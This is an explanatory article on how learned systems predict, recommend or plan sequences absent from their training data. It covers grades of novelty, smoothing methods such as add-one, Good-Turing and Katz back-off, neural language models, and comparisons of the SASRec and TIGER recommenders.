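# Predicting and planning action sequences that a learned system has never seen

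## What counts as an action sequence the system has never seen?

An action sequence is an ordered list of actions or events, such as the products a customer buys over a year, the moves of a chess game, the steps an insurer takes to handle a claim, or the manoeuvres that take a car through a junction. Computer systems that work with such sequences usually learn from a record of earlier ones. A shop's software learns from past orders, an office's forecasting tool from a log of closed cases, and a driving system from recorded traffic or a scenario library, which is a stored collection of situations for training or testing. Each system must then handle customers, cases or roads whose sequences are at least partly missing from the record. How well it performs depends on what is missing and on which of three jobs it has.

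### Predicting, recommending and planning

A predictor forecasts what will happen next. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of this task for office work. A case is a list of events ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩, and its first k events form a prefix, the part that has already happened. Given the prefix, the system must predict the activity in event k+1. A prediction can be checked by waiting for the next event, but in practice researchers hold back part of the record as a test set, train on the rest and count the correct predictions. A perfect score is often impossible because two cases with the same prefix can continue differently, and a model that predicts a single activity must then be wrong about at least one of them.

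A recommender chooses which items to offer a user. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the standard procedure as scoring every item for its relevance to the user, ranking the items and showing the top of the list. A sequential recommender does this using the user's earlier choices, in order. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile, 2019) distinguishes the prediction question of which item the user will interact with next from the question of whether we can get the user to interact with an item we recommend. Only the second question is about the effect of an offer, and answering it properly takes a live experiment or a log of what the system offered and how people responded.

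Most research nevertheless scores recommenders as predictors, by how high they rank the item the person actually chose next. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, point out that a perfect predictor would recommend what people would have chosen anyway. They still find the method satisfactory, because how well a recommender models behaviour loosely correlates with how well it performs in live use. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) is more critical and argues that scoring on the next click ties a recommender to past trajectories and to whatever shaped them.

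Two simulations show that a high score for matching recorded choices does not prove that a recommender gives useful advice. Jeunen and colleagues compared six recommenders in an artificial shop and found that the usual test on held-back choices ranked them quite differently from a simulated live experiment. Jdidou (2026), in *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner*, simulated 3,000 learners, each with three weak units in a course of ten, and included an ideal recommender that always offered exercises from the weak units. Ranked by agreement with the log, this recommender came third of eleven when the learners chose every step themselves and tenth when the platform dictated 90% of the steps. Neither result shows how large the gap between matching the record and giving useful advice is in a real shop or school.

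A planner outputs a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses the definition of a valid plan from classical planning. An action is applicable in a state if the rules of the world allow it there, and applying it leads to a definite next state. A plan is executable if, starting from the initial state s₀, every action is applicable when its turn comes. It is valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. Programs such as the widely used checker VAL can test this automatically. As described in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL checks each action's preconditions and then compares the final state with the goal. Some tasks have no valid plan, and the right answer is then to declare them unsolvable.

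Predictions are judged against a recording of what happened, but plans are not. A plan can be valid even if nobody has carried it out, and a plan that has worked many times can fail if one of its preconditions no longer holds.

### Why no record is complete

If each step in a ten-step sequence can be any of 50 actions, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible sequences. A firm that has recorded a million different sequences has seen about one in 100 billion of them.

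That figure overstates the problem, since no customer or clerk would produce most of these sequences. Coverage depends far more on how many continuations make sense at each step than on how long the firm has been collecting data. If five make sense, there are 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million, and the record covers at most about a tenth of them. If only three do, there are 59,049, and a million cases could plausibly cover nearly all of them.

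Real logs fall at both extremes. Weytjens and Weber counted the prefixes in seven office logs. One, BPI15, has 324 kinds of activity, and 168,344 of its 201,243 prefixes are distinct, so few repeat. A log of payment requests has 18 kinds of activity and only 245 distinct prefixes among 30,153, and the ten most common make up 78% of the log's prefixes.

Short pieces of a sequence are easier to cover than whole ones. Fifty actions form only 2,500 possible transitions (pairs in which the second action directly follows the first), while a million sequences of ten actions contain nine million transitions. A system can therefore have seen every transition many times but almost none of the possible whole sequences. In a big shop, the data can't cover even the transitions. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of office-product reviews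 with 77,552 items, which form about six billion ordered pairs, but only 1.8 million recorded interactions.

*VilPact* (2022) is a test built on videos of people doing things at home. It has 157 actions in sequences of about five, which allows some 95 billion combinations, but its training and validation data contain only 1,969 distinct sequences. Every action in the 510 test videos also appears in training, but the full sequence appears there for only 121 of them. Getting the other 389 right requires compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts correctly.

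### Five grades of novelty

"Never seen" can mean at least five things, roughly from mild to severe:

1. The whole sequence is new, but every step in it is familiar.
2. The prefix is new, so nothing in the record starts the same way.
3. A transition is new, although both of its actions are known.
4. An action is new.
5. The prefix is familiar, but the world has changed and it now continues differently.

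The grades overlap, and a single case can pass through several of them. Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, devised a set of toy logs that make this easy to follow. The main one has five cases:

- A, B, C1, C2, C3, D, E
- A, B, C2, C1, C3, D, E
- A, B, C2, C3, C1, D, E
- A, B, C3, C1, C2, D, E
- A, B, C3, C2, C1, D, E

A and B could be the arrival and registration of an insurance claim, C1 to C3 three checks, D the decision and E the letter to the customer. The three checks have six possible orders, and the log contains five. The missing order is C1, C3, C2. Every transition in it appears in the log, with C1 to C3 in the second case, C3 to C2 in the fifth and C2 to D in the fourth.

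The table follows a new claim that takes the missing order. For each step, it lists the next actions that a lookup baseline would find in the log, with their counts. This baseline predicts the action that most often followed the same prefix or, if the log doesn't contain that prefix, the same last action.

| Prefix so far | What followed this prefix | What followed its last action | What comes next |
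|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (5) | B (5) | B |
| A, B | C2 (2), C3 (2), C1 (1) | C2 (2), C3 (2), C1 (1) | C1 |
| A, B, C1 | C2 (1) | C2 (2), D (2), C3 (1) | C3 |
| A, B, C1, C3 | nothing on record | D (2), C1 (2), C2 (1) | C2 |
| A, B, C1, C3, C2 | nothing on record | C3 (2), C1 (2), D (1) | D |
| A, B, C1, C3, C2, D | nothing on record | E (5) | E |

The prefix becomes new at the fourth action. From there the baseline can use only the last action, and it predicts badly. After C2 it would predict a check that the office has already done, because D followed C2 in only one of the five cases. Abb and colleagues still expect a good model to predict D here. In all five recorded cases, each check happens once and D follows when all three are done, whatever their order. A model that has learned this pattern can predict D without having seen the sixth order. One step later the prefix is still new, but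 even the baseline predicts correctly, because E has always followed D.

The sixth order may instead be missing because the office forbids it. Five cases cannot rule this out, but they give little reason to believe it. If all six orders are equally likely, the chance that five cases miss this particular one is (5/6)⁵, about 40%. The chance that a hundred cases miss it is around one in 80 million, so a hidden rule would then be the better explanation. Abb and colleagues call their expected answers only plausible, and hold that a real test needs data that determine the answer.

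A prefix can also be new just because a repeated step makes it longer. In another of their logs, the cases run A, B, C, D and A, B, B, C, D. A case that begins A, B, B, B, C matches neither, but every transition in it appears in the log, and D is the sensible forecast.

For an unseen transition, suppose that a clerk in the insurance office waives all three checks, so that D directly follows B. This transition is much harder to predict than to handle as part of the input. A system that has already observed D only has to forecast E, but a system that has only reached B has to forecast D, and simple counting gives that step a probability of zero. Models need another way to estimate the probability, and their methods differ considerably. Unseen transitions are also easy to overlook. Ding and colleagues note that earlier work on recommenders mostly looked for rare or new items, whereas a popular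 item can follow a purchase that it has never followed before. In the eight sets of learning records that Jdidou examined, between 1% and 72% of the test steps were transitions that never occurred in training.

A system has less information to predict from when the action itself is new. In a third toy log, every case runs A, B, C, and then a new case begins A, F. The log contains no information about what F is or what follows it. Abb and colleagues accept two responses: an explicit "unknown", or a guess of C because C always came third, ideally with a warning that the guess is based on position alone. Many models are also limited to choosing their answer from a fixed list of the activities in the training data. Weytjens and Weber's models, for instance, give every activity outside that list the same "unknown" code, so they can't distinguish one new activity from another.

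The fifth kind of novelty does not show in the actions at all. In a log with dates, C follows A and B in two cases from 2022, and D follows them in a case from 2023, after the process changed. For a new case in 2023 or 2024 the expected answer is D. A lookup baseline that ignores dates finds the prefix A, B three times and answers C by two to one. It has no sign that anything is amiss, since the prefix could hardly be more familiar. (With a single case from 2023, the switch to D might of course be chance and not change. Abb and colleagues stipulate the change; a real office would have to infer it.)

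Whether a sequence counts as new depends on how much detail one compares. Abb and colleagues treat two prefixes as identical if the activities and their order match. If the comparison also includes the employee who did each step, the sum of money or the exact time, almost every case becomes unique. Much of that novelty is harmless. For example, if activity C followed activity B when the sum was €2 and when it was €499, it will probably also follow when the sum is €200.

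### Absent from the data, or out-of-distribution?

Data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source or process than the training data. People often use the term for all unseen sequences, but a sequence can be absent from the training data and still come from the same process. If the insurance office does its three checks in random order, the next claim has a one-in-six chance of taking the order missing from the log, even though nothing about the office has changed. The dated log is the reverse case, because the prefix is well represented in the data but the process behind it has changed.

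An unseen item is not necessarily out-of-distribution, since a shop with a long catalogue can sell some item for the first time every day without any change in its customers. The literature does not always make this distinction. Ding and colleagues, for example, report that earlier studies treat rare and unseen items as out-of-distribution.

A new case normally falls outside the recorded examples, and this does not by itself mean that the world has changed. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that when each data point is described by more than a hundred numbers, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the training points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds that generalization in such data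 requires going beyond the hull even when training and test points come from the same distribution. Purchases and office steps are not points in space, so these results apply to them only by analogy.

A transition can be new because behaviour has changed or because the transition is rare, and telling these apart takes some care. Hidasi and Czapp tracked how many transitions between products appeared for the first time on each day of a shopping log. The rate fell at first and then settled at a fairly high level, which they attributed to constantly changing behaviour. An unchanging process with a very long tail of rare combinations could equally produce this pattern. Their other comparison is stronger evidence of change over time. They built two test sets of equal size, one from the last event of each sequence and one only from a later period. In two of three shopping datasets, the later-period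 test set shared clearly fewer transitions with the training data. The third dataset covers just 18 days, and its two test sets overlapped with the training data about equally, as one would expect if change over time is the cause.

Sequences that are merely absent from the data need a different remedy from those produced by a changed process. More data from the same process will slowly fill in the absent sequences, but more data from before a change can make predictions worse by outweighing the few cases that came after it. A test on randomly held-out cases estimates performance on new cases from the old process, not on cases from a changed one. It also weights each grade of novelty by how often it occurs, so where novelty is rare, the average score reflects familiar cases almost entirely. In the five office logs that Abb and colleagues checked, more than 80% of the test prefixes also appeared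 in the training data.

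## How can a statistical model give odds to something it has never seen?

A model that relies only on counts gives any unseen transition a probability of zero, because it divides the number of times the second action followed the first by the number of times anything followed the first. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, explain why a zero does more damage than an ordinary error. A model multiplies the probabilities of a sequence's steps, so a single zero gives the whole sequence a probability of zero, however common the other steps are. Because probabilities must sum to one, underestimating the unseen transitions also means overestimating the recorded ones in total.

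Every remedy moves some probability from what is in the record to what is not. The remedies differ in how much probability they move and where they put it. Most of them come from research on language, where a word corresponds to an action and a new sentence to a new sequence.

### Adding to the counts

Suppose a log contains ten steps taken directly after action A. B came next six times and C four times, and there are ten possible actions. Raw counts give B 60%, C 40% and the other eight actions 0%. Add-one smoothing adds one to every count before dividing, which brings the total to 20. B then gets 35%, C gets 25% and each of the other eight gets 5%, for a combined 40%.

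The general formula is (r + k)/(N + sk), where r is an action's count, N the number of observations, s the number of possible actions and k the amount added to each count. With the same log, reducing k from 1 to 0.1 lowers the total probability of the eight unseen actions from 40% to 0.8/11, or about 7%.

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, explains that the choice k = 1 follows from assuming that every possible set of counts is equally likely before the data arrive, an assumption he attributes to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. In the example, ten observations can spread over ten actions in 92,378 ways, and only 405 of these involve exactly two actions. If the assumption held, about one log in 228 would show exactly two actions after A, and a typical log would show five. The ten observations are therefore evidence against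 the 40% estimate.

The problem grows with the number of possible actions. In *FNLP lecture 6*, Lascarides gives an example with a vocabulary of 17,231 words and a two-word phrase that occurs 100 times, ten of them followed by the same word. Add-one smoothing cuts the probability of that word from 10% to about 0.06% and gives about 99% of the total probability to words that have never followed the phrase. Gale and Sampson report that, in tests on real language data, add-one smoothing was less accurate than raw counts for everything that appeared in the sample, and some of its estimates were wrong by a factor of several thousand.

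### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good-Turing estimate is calculated from the record, without a list of possible actions. Good published it in the same 1953 paper and credited the formula to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. If n₁ types (which can be species, words or transitions) occurred exactly once among N observations, the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly n₁/N.

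If one of the N observations in a record is removed at random, its type will be missing from the rest only if it had occurred exactly once. This is true of n₁ of the N possible removals, so the next observation from the same source should be of a new type with probability of about n₁/N.

After A, no action occurred exactly once, so n₁ is zero and the Good-Turing estimate gives the eight unseen actions 0%. Add-one gave them 40% because its estimate depends on how many actions the list contains. If the list had 100 entries, add-one would use the same ten observations to give 98/110, or 89%, of the probability to actions that had never followed A. The Good-Turing estimate would still be zero, since it depends only on how often rare types turned up. Good objected that the methods of Jeffreys and of W. E. Johnson, who proposed the version with a general k, ignore that information.

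The estimate of zero isn't credible either. If the eight actions made up 10% of what follows A, there would be a 35% chance of seeing none of them in ten observations. If one of the four Cs had been a D, the estimate would have been 10% instead of 0%. Good says his results apply better the larger n₁ is, which rules out a case where n₁ is zero.

The estimate becomes useful with more data. If a log contains 1,000 observed transitions and 120 are of types that occurred only once, about 12% of the next ones should be new. Good applied the same method to a sample of 8,045 nouns from an essay by Macaulay, in which 990 appeared only once. He estimated a 12.3% chance that the next noun would be new, give or take half a percentage point.

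We can use these figures to estimate how often new transitions will occur, but not which ones. An office with 100 kinds of activity has 10,000 possible transitions, and at least 9,000 of them must be missing from a log of 1,000. The 12% could be spread thinly over all the missing transitions or concentrated almost entirely on fifty of them. Gale and Sampson say explicitly that the method doesn't determine how to divide the total.

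Good also applied the estimate to action sequences, using 385 chess games published in 1951. He treated two openings as the same if their first six moves matched. This gave 174 different openings, of which 126 occurred once. A player who learned all 174 could therefore expect to recognise only about 67% of future openings.

The same approach corrects the estimates for types that did occur. A type with r occurrences should count as r* = (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ occurrences, where nᵣ is the number of types that occurred r times. In the chess example, 126 openings occurred once and 22 occurred twice, so an opening that occurred once should count as 2 × 22/126, or 0.35 of an occurrence. Good smoothed the numbers first and got 0.39. This gives each such opening a probability of 0.1%, compared with 0.26% from the raw count.

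All of this assumes that further draws come from the same source. Good states this condition for his chess figure and also requires a random sample. Gale and Sampson add that the theory treats observations as independent, like throws of a die, which is usually false but often harmless. It may do harm in an office log. If one clerk takes an odd shortcut three times in a week, the shortcut no longer counts among the types that occurred once, yet the next clerk's odd shortcuts are as likely to be new as before. The estimate will then be too low for new clerks. If the process changes, the estimate can be wrong by any amount.

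### Backing off and finding the nearest match

To decide which unseen continuations are likely, a model needs evidence from somewhere else in the record. Back-off takes it from a shorter prefix. Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component*, introduced the method for a speech recogniser at IBM, and it has three steps:

1. Lower the small counts, using the Good-Turing correction, and leave counts above about five alone.
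2. Add up the probability that this frees.
3. Share it among the continuations that never followed this prefix, in proportion to their probability after a prefix with the oldest action dropped.

If the shorter prefix is also missing from the log, the model drops another action, and so on. In the example with A, B's count stays at 6. Suppose the correction lowers C's count from 4 to 3.5. That frees half an observation in ten, or 5%, for the eight actions never seen after A. Because A is a single action, dropping it leaves no prefix, so the model shares out the 5% in proportion to each action's overall frequency in the log. If D accounts for half of all occurrences of those eight actions and E for a tenth, D gets 2.5% and E gets 0.5%. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, point out that Katz takes the size of the correction from the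 whole collection of transitions. The unseen actions therefore get a nonzero probability even though no action followed A exactly once.

Katz trained his model on about 750,000 words of office correspondence and tested it on 100 sentences. He measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to predict as the actual text. When each word was predicted from the previous two, Katz's back-off method scored 88 and two rival methods scored 89 and 91, a difference too small to mean much on 100 sentences. Chen and Goodman later found that Katz's method did better than one of those rivals on large training sets and worse on small ones.

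They also describe a case where backing off gives a poor estimate. In some collections of text, "Francisco" is common but only ever follows "San". A model that backs off to overall frequency will give "Francisco" too high a probability after words it has never followed. A model of shop purchases would make the same error with a popular ink cartridge that customers buy only after one particular printer. A method by Kneser and Ney avoids this by counting how many different words a word has followed, and a variant of it beat every other method that Chen and Goodman tested.

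Shortening the prefix can also remove information needed for the prediction. In the insurance example from the previous section, the new claim's checks follow the one order missing from the log, C1, C3, C2. To find a match, back-off has to shorten the prefix to its last two steps, C3 and C2. The only recorded case with that pair continued with C1, so the simplest version of back-off predicts a check the office has already done, as the lookup baseline did. The dropped part of the prefix contained the evidence that C1 was complete.

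Another approach keeps the whole prefix and looks for the most similar one in the record. *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from 2012, in which Le and colleagues aligned an unseen prefix with known ones instead of giving a default answer.

The result depends on how similarity is measured. One way is to count how many swaps of neighbouring steps would turn one prefix into the other. By this measure, the new claim is one swap away from two recorded prefixes, with the checks in the orders C1, C2, C3 and C3, C1, C2. Both continued with the decision D, the sensible forecast. A common alternative is to count the steps one must insert, delete or replace. Deleting one check from the new prefix gives A, B, C1, C2 or A, B, C3, C2, so these become the nearest matches. They continued with C3 and C1 respectively, and both are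 wrong here.

### How a neural model produces a probability

In the methods so far, a person decides what counts as similar. A neural model learns it from the data. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, describe a design whose main steps carry over to any kind of action:

1. Each action has a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the model looks up the vectors of the actions in the prefix. Bengio and colleagues used between 30 and 100 numbers per word for vocabularies of about 17,000 words.
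2. The model combines these vectors into one that represents the prefix. In the 2003 design it joins the vectors of the last few words end to end and passes them through a layer of simple non-linear functions.
3. From the prefix vector, it computes a score for every possible action as a weighted sum, with a separate set of weights for each action.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

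If four actions have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 11.16, gives probabilities of about 66%, 24%, 9% and 0.4%. A power of e is always positive, so no action gets a probability of exactly zero. This solves the problem of raw counts, but it also gives some probability to steps the office strictly forbids.

The vectors and weights start as random numbers. After each training example, the training procedure changes them slightly to make the action that came next more probable. Two actions that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors, because similar vectors give good predictions for both.

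Actions with similar vectors share evidence. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom". If "dog" has a vector close to that of "cat", and "room" one close to that of "bedroom", training on this sentence also makes "A dog was running in a room" more probable, along with many other combinations. In an insurance office, claims that arrive by phone and by email might lead to much the same steps, so the two kinds of arrival would get similar vectors. If, in the log, requests for photographs follow only phone claims, the network will still give such a request a fair probability after an email, even though that transition never appears in the log. The inference fails if the office asks for photographs only because callers can't attach them.

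In the basic design, only the actions in the prefix share evidence through their vectors, and each possible next action keeps its own weights. Bengio and colleagues also describe a variant that represents the next word by its vector. This variant can handle a word from outside the vocabulary by giving it an average of the vectors of the words to which the model assigned high probability in that position, weighted by those probabilities. Some recommenders go further and let related products share parts of an item code.

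On a collection of English texts with 800,000 training words, the best combination of a neural network and a count-based model reached a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best purely count-based model. On 14 million words of news, the gap was smaller, 109 compared with 117. This pattern is consistent with sharing evidence helping most where data are scarce, although the two collections differ in more than size. Perplexity averages over all test words, so these figures don't separate new word combinations from familiar ones.

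Pfeiffer and colleagues note that a neural network produces a prediction whether or not it has seen the prefix before, and they count this as an advantage over methods that fall back on a default. But the prediction doesn't show how much data supports it. With a table of counts, a reader can check whether "60%" means six cases in ten or 6,000 in 10,000, and an empty row shows that there were none. A softmax output of 60% looks the same whether the prefix occurred thousands of times in the training data or was unlike anything in it.

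Part of the reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores −98, −99, −100 and −103 give the same probabilities as 2, 1, 0 and −3. If an unfamiliar prefix lowered every score by the same amount, the probabilities would not change. They can be more evenly spread on unfamiliar prefixes, but experiments are needed to tell whether that works as a warning.

### Why the data do not settle the answer

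Good anticipated the objection that every way of smoothing counts implicitly assumes something about the quantities it estimates. He replied that the assumptions can be local and mild, for instance that the number of types seen r times changes smoothly as r increases. That is a fair defence for estimating how much novelty to expect, but it doesn't help predict which new transition will occur, because a smooth curve through the counts treats all unseen transitions alike.

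A model can also fit one feature of the record closely and be badly wrong about another, as an example in Good's paper shows. The statistician Ronald Fisher had fitted a curve to the numbers of rare and common species among 15,609 moths from a light trap, and it matched them very well. Good used a slightly modified form of the curve to calculate the chance that two moths caught at random belong to the same species. He got about 2.4%, but the catch itself gives 3.9%, with an error of less than 0.1 percentage points.

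There is often nothing to check a forecast against when the sequence is unseen. In the insurance log, the decision D always follows the completed checks and is always the sixth step. A model could learn either rule, and both fit the log perfectly. Both rules also predict D for the missing order of checks, so a correct forecast there doesn't show which one the model has learned.

The two rules give different predictions when an office repeats a check. After A, B, C1, C2, C1, a model that has learned the position predicts D, because D is the sixth step, while one that has learned the checks predicts C3, because that check is still missing. No number of further cases like the five on record would help to choose between the rules. Which one a model learns depends on what the designer built in, such as whether the model receives each step's position as an input, how many earlier steps it can use,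 and which patterns it learns first in training.

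## How well do recommenders predict a choice that never followed the last one?

Online shops are a good test of how far shared evidence helps with unseen transitions, because most purchases there are of an item that never directly follows the buyer's previous item elsewhere in the data. Ding and colleagues compared two recommenders on seven public datasets. One treats every item as a separate unit, and the other represents each item as a sequence of parts that different items can share. Five of the datasets contain Amazon reviews, and the other two cover games on Steam and businesses on Yelp. Both recommenders had to predict the last item in each person's history from the items before it.

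### Two ways to represent an item

SASRec (Kang and McAuley, 2018) gives each item a single code and its own vector. To predict a person's next choice, it weights the items in their history by relevance to that choice and combines their vectors. It then ranks every item in the catalogue by how well its vector matches the result.

TIGER, which Rajput and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes each item as a short string of tokens. Researchers call this string a semantic ID because it comes from the item's description. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Semantic ID Construction for Generative Recommendation*, describe the method, which in the version that Ding and colleagues used works like this:

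1. A language model turns the item's description into a vector.
2. TIGER looks for the closest match in a codebook of 256 standard vectors. The number of the match is the first token.
3. It subtracts the match and repeats the search on the remainder with a second codebook, then a third.
4. A fourth token separates items that have the same first three.

TIGER might represent a camping lantern as the tokens 41-7-88-0 and a headlamp as 41-7-203-0. It predicts the tokens one at a time. If it gives 41 a probability of 20%, then 7 a probability of 50% and then 88 a probability of 10%, the lantern's probability is 1%. Evidence that people buy headlamps after camping stoves also raises the probability of 41-7, and therefore of the lantern.

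Ding and colleagues score the ranked lists with NDCG@10. When a case has one right answer, its score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if that answer is in the top ten and 0 otherwise. A right answer ranked first scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. The final score is the average over all cases.

### Sorting the test cases by what the record contains

An average doesn't show which cases a model gets right, so Ding and colleagues sorted the test cases by how the right answer relates to the training data. Suppose a customer buys a tent, then a stove, then a lantern, and the model must predict the lantern. The table shows what the training data must contain for this case to get each label, along with each label's results on the Sports dataset (Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor goods).

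| Label | Example of what other customers did | Share of cases | SASRec | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | stove, then lantern | 5.1% | 0.2816 | 0.1656 |
| Generalization (all types) | at least one of the four patterns below | 84.7% | 0.0128 | 0.0179 |
| – Substitutability | tent, something else, then lantern | 5.4% | 0.0732 | 0.1059 |
| – Symmetry | lantern, then stove | 1.4% | 0.0767 | 0.0963 |
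| – Transitivity | stove, then gas; someone else bought gas, then lantern | 15.1% | 0.0433 | 0.0499 |
| – Second-order symmetry | cool box, then stove; someone else bought cool box, then lantern | 25.1% | 0.0321 | 0.0405 |
| Uncategorized | none of these | 10.2% | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

Second-order symmetry has two more forms. In one, the stove and the lantern were both followed by the same item. In the other, the lantern was followed by a third item, which was followed by the stove. A case can fit several types. The same relations can also start from an item up to four steps back in the history, such as the tent. The four rows for single types count only the closest version of each relation, and most of the remaining generalization cases are of the more distant kind.

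The labels describe the training data, not how a model makes its prediction. Even if someone in the training data bought a lantern right after a stove, a model may rank the lantern highly only because it sells well.

Both models do far better on repeated transitions than on new ones. SASRec scores 22 times as high on the memorization cases as on the generalization cases, and TIGER scores about nine times as high. Both score close to zero on the uncategorized cases, which suggests that the labels are relevant to prediction.

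### Which cases produce the average

The overall score is the average of the three groups, weighted by their size. For Sports this gives:

- SASRec: 0.051 × 0.2816 + 0.847 × 0.0128 + 0.102 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0144 + 0.0108 + 0.0000 = 0.0252
- TIGER: 0.051 × 0.1656 + 0.847 × 0.0179 + 0.102 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0084 + 0.0152 + 0.0000 = 0.0236

These totals match the overall scores that Ding and colleagues report, 0.0253 for SASRec and 0.0237 for TIGER, apart from rounding. About 57% of SASRec's total comes from the 5.1% of cases that repeat a recorded transition. SASRec therefore scores higher overall, although TIGER is 40% better on the unseen transitions that make up most of the test. If repeated transitions had made up less than about 3.8% of the cases, with everything else the same, TIGER would have scored higher.

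Steam, which has fewer items and longer histories, is the extreme case. In 37.4% of its test cases, the transition repeats a recorded one. Those cases account for about 95% of SASRec's score and 94% of TIGER's, so the overall scores barely measure how well either model predicts new transitions.

The next table gives TIGER's score relative to SASRec's in all seven datasets.

| Dataset | Share of repeated transitions | TIGER relative to SASRec on these | On generalization cases | Overall |
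|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 5.1% | −41% | +40% | −6% |
| Beauty | 8.6% | −35% | +57% | −12% |
| Science | 4.0% | −4% | +34% | +16% |
| Music | 6.9% | +2% | +18% | +11% |
| Office | 4.4% | +13% | +59% | +34% |
| Steam | 37.4% | +1% | +18% | +2% |
| Yelp | 4.2% | −44% | −9% | −20% |

In all seven datasets, TIGER does better relative to SASRec on unseen transitions than on repeated ones. Ding and colleagues sum up their results as "SASRec memorizes, TIGER generalizes", but SASRec is better on repeated transitions and TIGER on unseen ones only in Sports, Beauty and Science. TIGER is better on both in Music, Office and Steam, and SASRec is better on both in Yelp.

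The overall ranking also depends on how researchers train SASRec. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, who took most of their baseline figures from earlier papers, SASRec scores 0.0192 on Sports and TIGER scores 0.0225, the reverse of the order above. Ding and colleagues trained SASRec to rank the right item above all others, whereas the original TIGER paper trained it to rank the right item above one randomly chosen wrong item at a time. This probably explains much of the difference. Some of the reported advantage of semantic IDs may therefore have come from comparing them with a poorly trained SASRec.

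### Why shared tokens help, and what they cost

With 18,358 items, the Sports dataset has 337 million possible ordered pairs of items but only 65,536 possible pairs of first tokens. A transition between two items can therefore easily be new even when the transition between their first tokens has appeared before. Ding and colleagues found a repeated token transition of this kind for more than 99% of the test cases, counting tokens of items up to four steps apart. Much of the apparent generalization to new item transitions thus comes from repeating familiar token transitions.

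A match on the first token alone is weak evidence, because on average about 72 items in Sports share each first token. Matches on more leading tokens narrow the choice, and TIGER's lead over SASRec grows with the length of the match and with how often that match occurred in training. But SASRec, which doesn't use the tokens, also does better on these cases. Some of them must be easier, so the correlation doesn't prove that the tokens are responsible for TIGER's larger lead.

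To test this, Ding and colleagues changed the size of the codebooks. A smaller codebook forces more items to share tokens. With four-token codes, for instance, reducing the codebook from 1,024 entries to 64 raised the share of test cases with a match on at least two leading tokens from 37% to 69%. They repeated the comparison for four code lengths, keeping model size and training computation the same within each pair. On average, the smaller codebook raised the score on generalization cases by 10.24% and lowered it on memorization cases by 7.62%.

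This is much better evidence for the mechanism, because only the coarseness of the codes changed. But the gain is small in absolute terms. A 10% rise would take TIGER's generalization score on Sports from 0.018 to 0.020.

TIGER may do worse than SASRec on repeated transitions because its items share tokens. If buyers of one printer nearly always need one particular cartridge, SASRec can learn that pair directly, while TIGER has to divide probability among all cartridges with the same leading tokens. Ding and colleagues found that TIGER fell furthest behind when the transition between two specific items was common but the transition between their token groups was not.

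Ding and colleagues also combined the two models, since they are good at different cases. A system can't look up whether a case is a repeat, because that depends on the item it is trying to predict. They therefore used SASRec's confidence, the probability of its top choice. SASRec's scores counted for more in the combined ranking when its confidence was high, and TIGER's counted for more when it was low. Confidence was a useful signal because the proportion of repeated transitions rose steadily with it.

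The combination scored 0.0296 on Sports, 17% above SASRec alone, but a mixture with the same weights for every customer reached 0.0291. In the other six datasets, adjusting the weights to confidence improved the score by at most about 1%, and not at all on Steam. Nearly all the benefit came from using two different models rather than from recognising which cases were familiar.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation*, found that a large language model depended more on recorded transitions than TIGER did, despite its general knowledge of products. They trained a language model with four billion parameters on three Amazon datasets. For each user, they listed up to 50 items that had most often directly followed anything in the user's history. More of the language model's top five recommendations than of TIGER's were on this list.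 In five of six comparisons, the language model's advantage over TIGER was also larger for users whose next item was on the list than for other users. Enlarging TIGER to a similar size didn't remove the difference in reliance on the list, and Kim and colleagues leave its cause open.

### Items that are absent from the training data

Researchers call an item cold if it has no purchases or clicks in the training data. SASRec has no basis for ranking a cold item, because training has never adjusted the item's vector. TIGER can derive a semantic ID from the item's description, so in principle it could recommend a product on the day it goes on sale.

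The usual test is a poor measure of whether a recommender can predict a choice it never saw in training. It holds back each person's last item, but the training data still includes other people's later purchases, often of the same item. Liu and colleagues follow the original TIGER study in creating cold items artificially, by deleting a random 5% of the target items from the training data. These items come from the same period as the rest of the catalogue, so their descriptions and buyers probably resemble those of items that remain.

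In *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained on earlier interactions and tested on later ones. They divided each of seven datasets into five consecutive periods and tested on the last three. Depending on the dataset, 25% to 95% of the test targets were cold. They measured Hit@20, the share of test histories for which at least one of the top 20 recommendations was right.

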